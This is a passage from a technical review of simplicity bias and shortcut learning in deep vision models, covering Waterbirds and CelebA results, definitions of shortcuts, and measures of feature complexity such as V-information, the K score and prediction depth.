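# Simplicity bias and shortcut learning in deep vision models: how complex a feature is, and how much a network relies on it

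## Shortcuts, simple features and the proposed link between them

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes. For more than a decade the most accurate classifiers have been deep neural networks, which learn their own rules from labelled examples. A network can score well on test photographs while relying on the wrong evidence, such as the scenery behind an animal, and then fail when the scenery changes. Researchers call this shortcut learning. One proposed explanation is simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to use whatever features take little computation to extract from an image, which often include misleading cues.

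The standard example is Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues made for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) by cutting birds out of one collection of photographs and pasting them onto backgrounds from another. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. *Just Train Twice* (2021) reports that seabirds and waterfowl count as waterbirds and all other species as landbirds, and that 95% of the training images in each class have the matching background (ocean or lake for waterbirds, forest for landbirds). Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.

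A network that relies on the background will classify a gull in a bamboo forest as a landbird. Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard 50-layer network on these images and measured 97.3% average accuracy but 60.0% worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on whichever of the four combinations of bird and background the network handled worst. The network had fitted nearly all of its training images, including the exceptions where bird and background do not match, so the failure appeared only on new photographs. When the researchers stopped training before the network had fitted the exceptions, average accuracy was still 93.8%, but worst-group accuracy was 6.7%. A rule that used only the background would score about 95% on average and 0% on the worst group.

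Those figures are now out of date. A comparison in *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) lists 91.4% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds for group DRO, a method that uses background labels during training to minimise the loss on the worst group. The benchmark also has defects. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports results on a version with corrected labels, and finds that most methods lose a good deal of worst-group accuracy when the mix of species within the rare groups shifts.

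### How a network computes and learns

A deep network is a stack of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of its inputs, applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum and passes on the results, which are called the layer's activations. The first layer receives pixel values, and the last produces one score per class.

A feature is a property of an image that a network can compute and use, such as greenness or the outline of a webbed foot. Studies of trained networks use the word more narrowly. In *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024) treat a feature as a direction in the space of a layer's activations. They prefer directions to single neurons because networks appear to have many more features than neurons.

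Researchers use linear probes to find the layer at which a feature becomes readable. A linear probe is a linear model trained to predict a quantity from one layer's activations, without changing the network itself. If a probe can read "green" near the input but can read "ear" only near the output, then "ear" took more computation. Fel and colleagues base their complexity score on this idea. Many image networks, including the 50-layer one above, also have residual connections, which add a block's input to its output, so something computed early can reach the end without later layers computing it again.

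Training starts from random weights. The network classifies some images, a loss function measures how wrong the answers are, and gradient descent adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the loss. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual variant, does this on a small batch of images at a time. Nothing in the procedure specifies what a waterbird is, so the network can learn any rule that reduces the loss on the labelled images. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, add that cross-entropy, the most common loss for classification, encourages networks to stop learning once they have found a simple predictor.

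Five datasets come up repeatedly in this literature:

- MNIST: small greyscale images of handwritten digits.
- CIFAR-10: small colour photographs in ten classes, such as cars and trucks.
- ImageNet: over a million photographs in a thousand classes, the usual training set for large vision models.
- Waterbirds: the pasted birds described above.
- CelebA: celebrity faces. The task is to tell blond from dark hair, with gender as the misleading cue; only 1,387 of 162,770 training images show blond men. Sagawa and colleagues measured 94.8% average and 41.1% worst-group accuracy with standard training.

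### What counts as a shortcut

The core feature is the one that defines the class and keeps predicting the label when conditions change. In the Waterbirds dataset, it is the bird's anatomy. A spurious feature, such as the background, predicts the label in the training data but not in general. It becomes a shortcut when a model relies on it instead of the core feature. Reliance is how much the model's decisions change when someone alters or removes the feature.

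*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) separates two properties of a feature that earlier work had tended to conflate, predictivity and availability. Predictivity is how reliably a feature indicates the label in the training data. For a two-class problem with labels +1 and −1 and a feature value $z$, it is the probability that the sign of $z$ matches the label. The background in Waterbirds has a predictivity of 0.95. The bird determines the label, so its predictivity is 1, and a purely statistical learner with enough data would use the bird. Availability is how easily a network can extract and use a feature, regardless of how well the feature predicts the label. In the paper's synthetic experiments, high enough availability led networks to favour the less predictive of two features.

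A feature's availability depends on the network as well as the image. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small fully connected network to tell stars from moons, with the stars always in the top right or bottom left of the picture and the moons in the other two corners. The network could have used shape, or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. It used location instead, and its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes moved. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters everywhere in the image, could not have taken that shortcut. The two networks differ in their inductive bias, the set of assumptions that makes some solutions easier to learn than others. Geirhos and colleagues attribute a model's inductive bias to its architecture, training data, loss function and optimiser. One such bias is simplicity bias, the tendency of trained networks to favour simple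 functions, or features that take little computation to extract.

The field has no agreed definition of a shortcut. Geirhos and colleagues define it as a decision rule that does well on test data from the training distribution but fails on data from a different one. This definition is easy to apply with a suitable second test set, but it does not explain why the network learned the rule. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, count it as one of three traditions. Of the other two, one defines a shortcut by its non-causal relation to the label, and the other by its fragility under adversarial changes to the image.

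Their own definition compares two features within one model. Take background and bird. Collect pairs of images that differ in background but agree in bird class, and other pairs that agree in background but differ in bird class. For each collection, compute

$$S = \text{average of } \big([\text{same prediction}] - [\text{same true label}]\big),$$

where a bracket equals 1 if the two images of a pair satisfy it and 0 otherwise. The background is a shortcut relative to the bird if $S_{\text{background}} < S_{\text{bird}}$, and half the difference is the shortcut bias. A model that uses only the background gives different answers to two gulls in different places ($S_{\text{background}} = -1$) and the same answer to a gull and a sparrow in the same forest ($S_{\text{bird}} = 1$), so its bias is 1. A model that uses only the bird scores 0 on both.

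Li and colleagues describe shortcuts as easy to learn, but the formula does not include ease of learning. They also prove that if a core feature exists, any model with accuracy strictly between 0 and 1 has some shortcut relative to that feature. Finding a shortcut in this sense therefore shows little more than that the model makes mistakes.

Other papers include simplicity in the definition. Hermann and colleagues call the more available, less predictive feature the shortcut, which suits experiments where they set both properties by hand. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) defines spurious features as "simpler" features that fail to carry over to other settings. Defining the terms this way assumes part of the answer to whether simplicity causes shortcut learning. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) avoids this problem by defining both terms without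 reference to difficulty. In its definitions, a correlation is spurious if the feature is irrelevant to the intended task, and a shortcut occurs when a model bases its decisions on such a correlation.

### The argument from simplicity to shortcuts

The proposed link, set out as an argument, runs as follows:

1. Networks prefer features that are simple to extract.
2. Spurious features are often simpler than core features.
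3. So networks rely on spurious features.

Fel and colleagues conclude only that the bias towards simpler features "may be one of the sources" of shortcut learning. Their caution seems right, because each line of research needs its own kind of evidence.

Testing whether networks prefer simple features requires a measure of simplicity that does not depend on which features the network ended up using. Geirhos and colleagues write that networks always learn the easiest possible solution, which is true by definition if "easiest" just means "what the network learned". They add that the real work lies in finding out what makes a solution easy. The test must also control for how well each feature predicts the label, since a preference for the better predictor needs no special explanation. A 2020 experiment by Shah and colleagues meets both conditions fairly well. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse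 Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) recounts that each image joined an MNIST digit to a CIFAR photograph, both halves predicted the label perfectly, and the trained networks' predictions depended on the digit alone. The 2026 paper also reports that, in its own analysis, networks do generally learn the photograph. Both findings could hold, because a network may represent a feature that its decisions hardly use.

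Controlled experiments on artificial images cannot establish that spurious features are often simpler than core ones, because the experimenter decides which feature is simple. Establishing this requires measuring both kinds of feature in ordinary datasets with the same measure. The two properties are logically independent, since a feature's complexity depends on the image and the network, while whether it is spurious depends on what the user wants to know. The survey gives the example of classifying birds by habitat, which would make the background the relevant feature and the bird's anatomy the spurious one. Changing the task in this way would not change the pixels or the work needed to read them.

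So a simple feature need not be spurious. Colour is one of the simplest features, and it is the core feature for sorting ripe tomatoes from green ones. Spurious features can also be complex. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) added tiny watermarks to MNIST digits, drawn from a bank of random patterns. The watermarks helped to predict the label in training but had nothing to do with the digit, and a network had to memorise the whole bank to exploit them. It is harder to judge how simple the spurious feature is in the X-ray classifier that Geirhos and colleagues describe. The classifier had learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, for example by a metal token in the image, and combined this with the hospital's rate of pneumonia. A metal token seems simpler than pneumonia to people, but that impression doesn't show how much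 computation a network needs to detect either.

Even if networks do prefer simple features and spurious features are usually simpler, networks could rely on spurious features for other reasons, several of which the survey lists. Models tend to learn shortcuts when the core feature is noisier than the spurious one, which is a difference in predictivity. Very large models can memorise the few training images that contradict the shortcut, as the Waterbirds network probably did, which removes the pressure to learn a better feature. In some datasets, models learn the spurious feature even though it is not inherently easier to learn. Showing that simplicity causes the reliance would require changing how simple a feature is, or how strong the bias is, while keeping everything else fixed, and checking whether reliance changes.

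### Why the same bias gets credit for good generalisation

Researchers saw simplicity bias as a benefit before they saw it as a problem. Networks usually have many more adjustable weights than training examples, and they can memorise images with random labels, so classical theory predicts that they should do badly on new images, yet they mostly do well. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) proposes a reason that does not depend on the details of training. When a network's weights are picked at random, some functions from inputs to outputs turn up far more often than others, and the frequent ones are simple.

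They tested this on a network small enough to study by counting. It had seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units and one binary output. Seven binary inputs give 128 possible input patterns and therefore $2^{128}$ possible functions. The authors drew up to ten billion random settings of the weights and recorded how often each function appeared. By their estimate the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude, and every high-probability function had low Lempel-Ziv complexity, meaning that a standard compression scheme could write its table of outputs briefly. This agreed with a bound from algorithmic information theory,

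$$P(f) \le 2^{-a\tilde{K}(f) + b},$$

where $\tilde{K}(f)$ approximates the length of the shortest description of the function $f$, and $a$ and $b$ are constants that do not depend on $f$. They found a similar pattern in a four-layer convolutional network labelling 1,000 CIFAR-10 images.

Explaining good generalisation from this requires two further assumptions. Among the functions that fit the data, training has to pick each one with a probability roughly proportional to how often random weights would produce it, and the true function has to be simple itself. Valle Pérez and colleagues argue that real-world functions usually have enough structure to be simple. When they gave the small network complex random functions to learn, it generalised poorly, as their account predicts.

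This is consistent with the Waterbirds result, because the theory of Valle Pérez and colleagues concerns new images from the same distribution as the training set, where the background correctly indicates the type of bird 95% of the time. They also use "simple" to mean that a whole function has a short description, while the shortcut argument uses it to mean that a single feature takes little work to extract. The two properties may well be correlated, but evidence that networks favor functions with short descriptions is only indirect evidence that they favor features that are easy to extract.

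Marty and colleagues put the help and the harm into one formula. They model a trained network as a compressor that chooses the predictor $p$ with the lowest total cost

$$L(p) + N \cdot D(p),$$

where $L(p)$ is the number of bits needed to describe the predictor, $N$ the number of training examples and $D(p)$ the extra bits per example that its imperfect predictions cost. With little data the description dominates and the simplest adequate predictor wins. With more data accuracy dominates. If the core feature is more complex but more predictive than the spurious one, the switch to it comes at

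$$N^* = \frac{L(\text{core}) - L(\text{spurious})}{D(\text{spurious}) - D(\text{core})}.$$

They tested this on coloured MNIST digits that also carried the watermarks. Colour was the simple spurious feature, and the bias did harm by making networks rely on it until the training set was large enough. The bias helped with the watermarks, because it kept networks using the digit until there was so much data that memorising the watermark patterns became worthwhile. Predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976 across the configurations. However, each candidate predictor in the theory uses a separate set of features, and real networks shifted gradually where the theory predicts an abrupt switch.

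*To Use or not to Use Muon* reports experiments that support the same conclusion. They compare SGD with Muon, a newer optimiser that learns several features more evenly, on MNIST digits with an added spurious pixel. Muon did better when the pixel was bright, but SGD did better when it was faint, because the digit was then the dominant feature and SGD's bias favoured it.

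## How the complexity of a feature is measured

Claiming that networks prefer simple features requires a way to measure simplicity. Published measures apply to different kinds of object. Some rate a whole function, such as the rule by which a network turns the pixels of a Waterbirds picture into a label. Some rate one feature that the rule may use, such as the forest background. Others rate one example, such as a picture of a gull in a forest, by how much processing the network needs before its answer settles.

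The argument from simplicity to shortcuts compares features, so evidence about whole functions or single images bears on it only through further assumptions.

### The complexity of a whole function

Many networks use a nonlinearity called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Such a network divides the space of possible images into regions and computes one linear formula in each. One measure of complexity is the number of regions, which indicates how often the function can bend. Another writes the function as a sum of waves and counts it as simple if low-frequency waves dominate. Frequency here means how quickly the output changes as the input changes, whereas the spatial frequency of a picture is how fine its detail is.

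Sensitivity is easier to measure on a large network. One version takes two images from different classes, blends the first into the second in small steps, and records the class score $s$ at each step. The measure is

$$S = \text{average of } \frac{1}{\lVert x_1 - x_2 \rVert}\sum_q |s_{q+1} - s_q|,$$

the total movement of the score divided by the distance between the images. Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, point out that this measure cannot separate a complex function from a simple one with large outputs. A straight line that rises by 10 and a wave that makes ten swings of size 1 both have a total movement of 10. Their argument uses a Taylor expansion. If a perturbation has size at most $\varepsilon$ and $M_k$ bounds the $k$-th derivative of $f$ nearby, the output changes by at most

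$$|f'(x)|\,\varepsilon + \sum_{k=2}^{d} \frac{M_k}{k!}\,\varepsilon^k.$$

A large total can come from a steep slope or from strong curvature, and the sum alone does not reveal which.

Chang and colleagues propose a definition for functions of one variable that separates the two: $d \cdot M_d / \sum_k M_k$, where $d$ is the highest order of derivative that contributes. It grows when high-order derivatives make up a large share of the total. The definition suits smooth functions better than ReLU networks, whose second derivative is zero wherever it exists. For CLIP, a large model that matches images with text, they instead compare sensitivity to coarse and fine image detail.

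The fourth option is description length, which Marty and colleagues use in their theory of feature choice. The ideal version is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes the function, but no algorithm can calculate it in general. Marty and colleagues approximate it with prequential coding, which adds up the bits needed to encode each new label using a learner trained on the earlier ones. The result depends on the learner as well as the function, since a learner with useful knowledge built in needs fewer bits.

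These measures give a whole network one complexity score rather than scoring each feature. If a network uses both the forest background and the bird's beak, the score doesn't show how much of the complexity comes from each. Researchers can get around this by defining one predictor that uses only the background and another that uses only the bird, but they must know the features in advance and be able to separate them. They usually can't do either for a network trained on ordinary photographs.

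### Why Shannon information cannot measure difficulty

A natural first attempt is to ask how much information an image contains about a feature. Claude Shannon's mutual information answers this as a reduction in uncertainty,

$$I(x; z) = H(z) - H(z \mid x),$$

where $x$ is the image, $z$ is the value of the feature, $H(z)$ is the uncertainty about the feature before seeing the image and $H(z \mid x)$ is what remains afterwards.

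However, mutual information assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. Fel and colleagues illustrate the problem with encryption. If someone encrypts every image with a fixed key, each image still corresponds to exactly one encrypted image, so the mutual information between image and feature is unchanged. But anyone without the key would find "green" far harder to read from the encrypted version. Shuffling the pixels in a fixed order has a similar but milder effect.

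A neural network computes all its features from the pixels without any randomness, so a perfect observer who sees the image has no uncertainty about any of them. By Shannon's measure, the image contains complete information about both greenness and whiskers. Mutual information still reflects how much each feature varies across images, but not how much computation it takes to extract the feature.

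A related theorem is the data processing inequality, by which no computation on $x$ can increase its mutual information with $z$. This is sensible for a communication channel but less suited to deep learning, where early layers are meant to transform pixels so that later layers can predict more easily.

### V-information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, repaired the definition by limiting the observer. Their predictive family, written $\mathcal{V}$, is the set of decoders that the observer may use. Each decoder $\eta$ takes either an image or a blank input $\varnothing$, and returns a probability distribution over the possible values of $z$. The V-entropy is the lowest average penalty that any permitted decoder can achieve, first without the image and then with it:

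$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(z) = \inf_{\eta \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log \eta(\varnothing; z)\big], \qquad H_{\mathcal{V}}(z \mid x) = \inf_{\eta \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log \eta(x; z)\big].$$

The penalty $-\log \eta$ is large when the decoder gave a low probability to the value that actually occurred. V-information is the difference between the two:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(x \to z) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(z) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(z \mid x).$$

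If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible decoder, $\mathcal{V}$-information equals Shannon's mutual information. Xu and colleagues also require that, for every prediction a decoder in $\mathcal{V}$ can make, $\mathcal{V}$ contains a decoder that makes that prediction for every input. The observer can then ignore the image, so seeing it never makes the best prediction worse, and $\mathcal{V}$-information is never negative.

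V-information can be zero even when Shannon mutual information is not. For example, suppose two pixels $a$ and $b$ are each independently $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and the feature is $z = ab$, which is $+1$ when the pixels match. The two pixels determine $z$ completely, so the mutual information is one bit. But if the decoder is restricted to linear functions of $a$ and $b$, its best guess is always 0, because neither pixel correlates with $z$, and the V-information is 0. A single ReLU layer can compute $|a+b|$, which equals $ab + 1$, and a linear decoder can then recover $z$ perfectly from that layer.

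The layer has thus created usable information, although the data processing inequality means it cannot create Shannon information. Xu and colleagues give a larger-scale example in which a language-processing system can predict almost nothing from an encrypted message but a good deal from the decrypted one, even though the two are equivalent to an observer with unlimited computing power. V-information also depends on direction, because some functions are easy to compute but hard to invert. A limited observer may therefore be able to predict $z$ from $x$ much better than $x$ from $z$. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) adds that a layer can have high total information but low usable information about a quantity if it encodes that quantity in a highly nonlinear form.

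V-information is also easier to estimate than Shannon information, which is hard to estimate for data with many dimensions, such as images. Xu and colleagues prove that the error of a V-information estimate shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of examples, provided the decoders are simple enough, and they give an explicit bound for linear decoders.

### The closed form for linear probes

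Fel and colleagues take $\mathcal{V}$ to be linear probes with Gaussian noise. Given the activations $h$ of a layer, a probe predicts that $z$ follows a normal distribution with mean $\psi(h)$, a linear function of $h$, and fixed variance $\sigma^2$. Without the activations, it predicts a normal distribution with a constant mean $\mu$ and the same variance.

For a normal distribution with mean $m$, the penalty is

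$$-\log \eta = \log\sqrt{2\pi\sigma^2} + \frac{(z - m)^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

The first term is the same for every probe and cancels when the two entropies are subtracted, which leaves

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(h \to z) = \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\Big(\min_{\mu}\mathbb{E}\big[(z-\mu)^2\big] - \min_{\psi}\mathbb{E}\big[(z-\psi(h))^2\big]\Big).$$

The best constant guess is the average of $z$, so the first minimum is $\text{Var}(z)$, the variance of the feature. The second minimum is the mean squared error of ordinary linear regression. Regression textbooks define the coefficient of determination as

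$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{mean squared error}}{\text{Var}(z)},$$

which is the fraction of the variance that the regression explains. The difference in brackets is therefore $\text{Var}(z) \cdot R^2$. Setting $\sigma^2 = \tfrac12$ removes the factor in front:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(h \to z) = \text{Var}(z) \cdot R^2.$$

The information-theoretic measure therefore reduces to fitting a linear regression from a layer to the feature and calculating how much of the feature's variance it explains.

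Fel and colleagues write the probe as a matrix times the activations, without a constant term, so its output can have a non-zero average only if the activations do. The features in their study are never negative, so their averages are above zero. The derivation therefore needs either a probe with an intercept or data that has been centred by subtracting the average.

### The complexity score K

Fel and colleagues score a feature by how early linear probes can read it. They average the V-information over the $n$ layers that they probe and subtract the average from one:

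$$K(z, x) = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\ell=1}^{n} I_{\mathcal{V}}\big(f_\ell(x) \to z\big),$$

where $f_\ell(x)$ stands for the activations of layer $\ell$. A score near 0 belongs to a simple feature that is readable throughout the network, and a score near 1 to a complex one. A sentence in the paper's main text gives the opposite direction, but the formula, the appendix and the results all treat 1 as complex.

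In an example with invented numbers, a network has four layers and two features, each with variance 1. The first feature resembles a colour detector and the second a whisker detector.

| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Average | K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $R^2$ for the colour feature | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| $R^2$ for the whisker feature | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.34 | 0.66 |

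Fel and colleagues applied the score to 10,000 features of a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, using 20,000 validation images. They found that colours and lines were among the simplest features, and structured parts such as whiskers and insect legs were among the most complex.

Because K is an average, features that develop differently across the layers can get the same score. A feature with $R^2$ values of 0.00, 0.15, 0.45 and 0.75 also gets 0.66, although the network builds it up steadily, while most of the whisker feature appears in the last layer. A feature that is easy to read early, disappears in the middle and returns at the end would also get a high score, despite needing little computation. The score also depends on which layers are probed. Probing three extra points late in the network would lower the score of every feature that becomes readable late, so scores are comparable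 only when they are measured at the same layers.

### Dependence on scale

The closed form's dependence on variance is a more serious weakness. Suppose the colour feature has variance 0.5 instead of 1. Its $R^2$ values stay the same, since a probe can read a rescaled feature as well as the original. But its V-information halves in every layer, so K rises from 0.04 to 0.52. If the variance halves again, K reaches 0.76 and the colour feature counts as more complex than the whisker feature. With a variance of 2, K would be about −0.92. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that the score has no strict bounds.

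They argue that the variance is typically around 1, because the inputs are centred and scaled and the network's normalisation steps tend to preserve this. They also report that scores fell between 0 and 1 in practice. Scores could fall in that range even if the variances were unequal, because a feature with a variance of 0.2 would score between 0.8 and 1.

Fel and colleagues obtained their features by writing the activations of the network's second-to-last layer as a sum $\sum_i z_i d_i$, where $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $z_i$ is its strength in the image. Multiplying $z_i$ by 10 and dividing $d_i$ by 10 leaves the sum unchanged but multiplies the variance of $z_i$ by 100. So unless the researcher fixes the length of each direction or standardises each feature, a feature's variance partly depends on an arbitrary choice of scale.

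A feature that is active in one image out of a thousand has low variance simply because it is rare, and without standardisation it would look complex. It would also tend to have low importance, since importance is the average size of a feature's contribution to the class score. Unequal variances could therefore create some correlation between complexity and low importance even if networks had no preference for simple features. Standardising every feature to variance 1 removes this problem and reduces K to one minus the average $R^2$.

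Another remedy is to let each probe fit its own noise variance in place of the fixed $\tfrac12$. The same derivation then gives $-\tfrac12 \log(1 - R^2)$, which does not depend on scale but grows without limit as $R^2$ approaches 1. Standardising seems the better choice, because with this formula one layer with a near-perfect probe could dominate the average.

### What the score assumes about the network

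Fel and colleagues want K to measure how much computation a feature requires. What they can observe is how much computation one trained network used before a linear probe could read it. The two agree only if every layer presents the feature as clearly as a network of that depth could. In their notation, $\mathcal{V}_\ell$ is the family of decoders that consist of $\ell$ layers followed by a linear probe, and the assumption is

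$$I_{\mathcal{V}}\big(f_\ell(x) \to z\big) = I_{\mathcal{V}_\ell}(x \to z).$$

The left side uses the layers that training produced. The right side uses the best layers possible.

The left side can never exceed the right, because the right side ranges over a set of candidates that includes the trained layers. If the two sides differ, the feature therefore looks more complex than it is. For example, one layer is enough to compute the two-pixel feature $ab$ from earlier, but a network might pass $a$ and $b$ along unchanged and combine them only in its tenth layer, because the product wasn't needed before then. A linear probe would not detect $ab$ in the first nine layers, so K would be high.

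Fel and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that a classifier gradually makes its training data linearly separable. This argument supports the assumption better for the classes than for any particular feature, because training optimizes each layer for the final classification, not for making a feature such as whiskers easy for a probe to decode. They also say that the assumption clearly fails early in training, when the network computes some features less directly than necessary. A fall in K during training may therefore mean that the network has found a more direct way to compute the feature, even though the feature's inherent difficulty hasn't changed.

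Even the ideal quantity on the right depends on the architecture. A sufficiently wide network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function, so nearly every feature would be simple if width were unlimited. The number of layers a feature needs is therefore informative only when the type and size of the layers are fixed.

*Beyond Distribution Shift* (Murali, Puli and colleagues, 2023) describes a case similar to the one with the stars and moons. The task is to tell even digits from odd ones, and the training images have a white patch in the bottom left corner for one class and in the bottom right for the other. A fully connected network learns to use the patch. A Deep Sets model cannot, because it cuts the image into pieces, processes each separately and combines the results without regard to their order, so it cannot tell the two corners apart. Fel and colleagues studied only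 one architecture, and they cite evidence that the layers of vision transformers, a newer family of image models, differ considerably from those of networks like theirs.

The shortcut argument is about which features are easy for a given kind of network, so it is acceptable for K to depend on the architecture. Its dependence on training is harder to accept, because K is measured on a network that has already learned which features to use, and a test of the bias needs an independent measure of simplicity. If a network relies heavily on a feature, training may well lead its early layers to compute that feature, which lowers K. The feature would then be simple because the network uses it, and a correlation between simplicity and use would be weak evidence that simplicity causes use.

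One way to break this circle is to measure how well a probe can read the feature from an untrained network with the same architecture and random weights, since the task has not influenced its layers. The measure is also plausibly connected to learning, because gradient descent starts from these weights and can use a feature that is already readable at the last layer by adjusting only the final weights. Researchers could take the feature values from a trained network, fit the probes to an untrained copy, and check whether the two rankings agree. The drawback is that colours and coarse patterns are probably much easier to read from random layers than whiskers or ears. If $R^2$ is near zero for all the harder features, the measure cannot rank them.

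### Kolmogorov and Levin complexity

Fel and colleagues relate their score to Kolmogorov complexity. The sequence 2, 4, 8, 16 continues for as long as anyone likes from a few lines of code, while most random sequences have no description shorter than themselves. Kolmogorov complexity ignores how long the program takes to run, and Levin complexity adds a charge for running time:

$$\min_{P}\big(|P| + \log T(P)\big),$$

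where $|P|$ is the length of a program $P$ that produces the object and $T(P)$ is the number of steps it takes. Unlike Kolmogorov's version, it is computable in principle, by running all short programs in parallel, one step at a time.

Fel and colleagues motivate K by comparing the layers up to some depth to a program that computes the feature. In this analogy, a feature that can be read from an early layer needs a shorter program with fewer steps. They do not prove a theorem that connects K to program length or the number of steps.

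Measuring a feature's complexity by depth and by program length can give different results. In the experiment by Marty and colleagues, every extra watermark pattern lengthens the description of a network that exploits the watermarks. A single wide layer with one unit per pattern could detect them all, so a feature that is complex by description length might be fairly simple by K. Deciding whether two points lie on the same winding line is the opposite case. A short program can follow the line step by step, but a feedforward network may need many layers if the line is long. Whether networks prefer simple features can therefore depend on which measure is used.

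### Redundancy

*Going Beyond Neural Network Feature Similarity* (Chen, Zhou and Yan, 2023) uses "feature complexity" in a different sense. A feature here is a single unit or channel of a layer, and two features are functionally equivalent if the network could swap them without changing what it computes. The complexity of a layer is the size of the largest set of its features in which no two are equivalent.

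One method estimates the complexity of a layer by merging units that do nearly the same job and counting the units left. The distance between two units is the sum of the squared differences between their incoming weights and between their outgoing weights. The algorithm merges the closest pair by summing their incoming weights and averaging their outgoing ones, then repeats. It stops when the smallest remaining distance exceeds a fraction $\beta$ of the largest. The result therefore depends on the researcher's choice of $\beta$.

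On CIFAR-10, the algorithm removed 77% of the parameters from VGG16, a 16-layer network, while accuracy fell only from 93.5% to 91.8%. On ImageNet, Chen and colleagues could remove only about 5% of the parameters from VGG networks and 10% from a 50-layer residual network, which they attribute to the task being harder. In the CIFAR-10 networks, complexity rose over the first layers, peaked in the middle and then fell.

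These numbers measure how varied a layer is, so a layer with 200 distinct colour detectors would count as more complex than one with 20 distinct detectors for animal parts. They do not show that a background is simpler than a bird. Fel and colleagues report that their score agrees with this approach, but they tested it against a different measure of redundancy, for single features. They switched off 10%, 50% or 90% of the neurons in the second-to-last layer and checked how similar the remaining activations were to the feature. The similarity fell more for complex features, meaning that fewer neurons carried them redundantly. This result agrees in direction with Chen and colleagues' idea, but the test did not compare the score with their algorithm.

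When Fel and colleagues added random noise to 2,000 images, the values of complex features (those with high K) varied more than those of simple ones. Differences in scale between features are unlikely to explain this result. Enlarging a feature's scale increases its response to noise and lowers its K, so scale differences alone would make the simple features vary more.

### Prediction depth: the difficulty of one image

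The third kind of measure applies to single images. Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021), in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, introduced prediction depth, which is the earliest layer from which a network's final prediction for an image can already be read and no longer changes. They compute it as follows:

1. Run the training images through the trained network and store the activations at each layer, including the raw input and the final output.
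2. For the image in question, find the 30 training images with the most similar activations at each layer, and take the most common label among them.
3. Find the earliest layer from which this label agrees with the network's own final answer at every later layer as well.

Suppose the labels for one picture, from the input to layer 5, are landbird, waterbird, landbird, waterbird, waterbird, waterbird, and the network's answer is waterbird. The prediction depth is 3, because every label from layer 3 onward matches the network's answer. The label at layer 1 also matches, but the depth is not 1 because the label at layer 2 is landbird.

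Prediction depth is measured against the network's answer, not the true label, so mistakes have a prediction depth too. A network that relies on the background may decide by its second layer that a gull in a forest is a landbird. The low depth shows that the network based its answer on something easy to detect, not that the answer is right. Baldock and colleagues also found shared mistakes at low depth when they trained 250 networks on different random subsets of CIFAR-10. Nearly all the networks agreed on images with low average depth, but for a minority of these images the shared answer was wrong. Predictions with low depth were still more accurate overall.

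Mislabelled and visually confusing images tend to have high prediction depths. By average depth, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) is the easiest of four datasets, followed by house numbers, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. Baldock and colleagues found that depths agree well between networks trained from different random starts. Depths correlated more strongly between VGG16 and an 18-layer residual network, both convolutional, than between VGG16 and a fully connected network.

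Prediction depth and K rate different objects and use different probes. Prediction depth uses nearest neighbours, which depend on the distance between whole activation vectors, so a feature that accounts for only a small part of the activations may not affect which images count as neighbours. The linear probe used for K can pick out that small part, so it may predict the answer several layers earlier than nearest neighbours do.

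To draw conclusions about features, a researcher needs to know which feature the network used on each image. Murali and colleagues compared the average prediction depth on a dataset with a spurious feature and on a version without it. They used this comparison to look for shortcuts in medical images, and also tried to connect prediction depth to V-information.

### How prediction depth relates to V-information

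The connecting idea is a version of V-information for one image $x$ with label $y$:

$$\text{PVI}(x \to y) = \log_2 \eta'(x; y) - \log_2 \eta(\varnothing; y).$$

The decoder $\eta'$ is trained to predict the label from the image, and $\eta$ from a blank input. The value is high when seeing the image makes the correct label much more probable, and its average over a dataset estimates the V-information about the label. Prediction depth is the layer at which a nearest-neighbour decoder becomes reliable, so it marks where the value crosses a threshold for that kind of decoder.

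Murali and colleagues prove a proposition on this basis. If images in the dataset with the spurious feature have sufficiently lower prediction depths than images in the dataset without it, then a convolutional network can extract more V-information about the label from the first dataset. The proof makes four assumptions:

- The layers after any given point in the trained network are the best decoder of their kind for the activations at that point.
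- From some layer $b$ onwards, the rest of the network is powerful enough to imitate a nearest-neighbour classifier.
- Each additional layer raises the V-information of the nearest-neighbour decoder by at least $\tau$ and at most $\varepsilon$.
- All but a fraction $\psi$ of the images with the spurious feature have depth at most $a$, and all but the same fraction of the others have depth greater than $b$.

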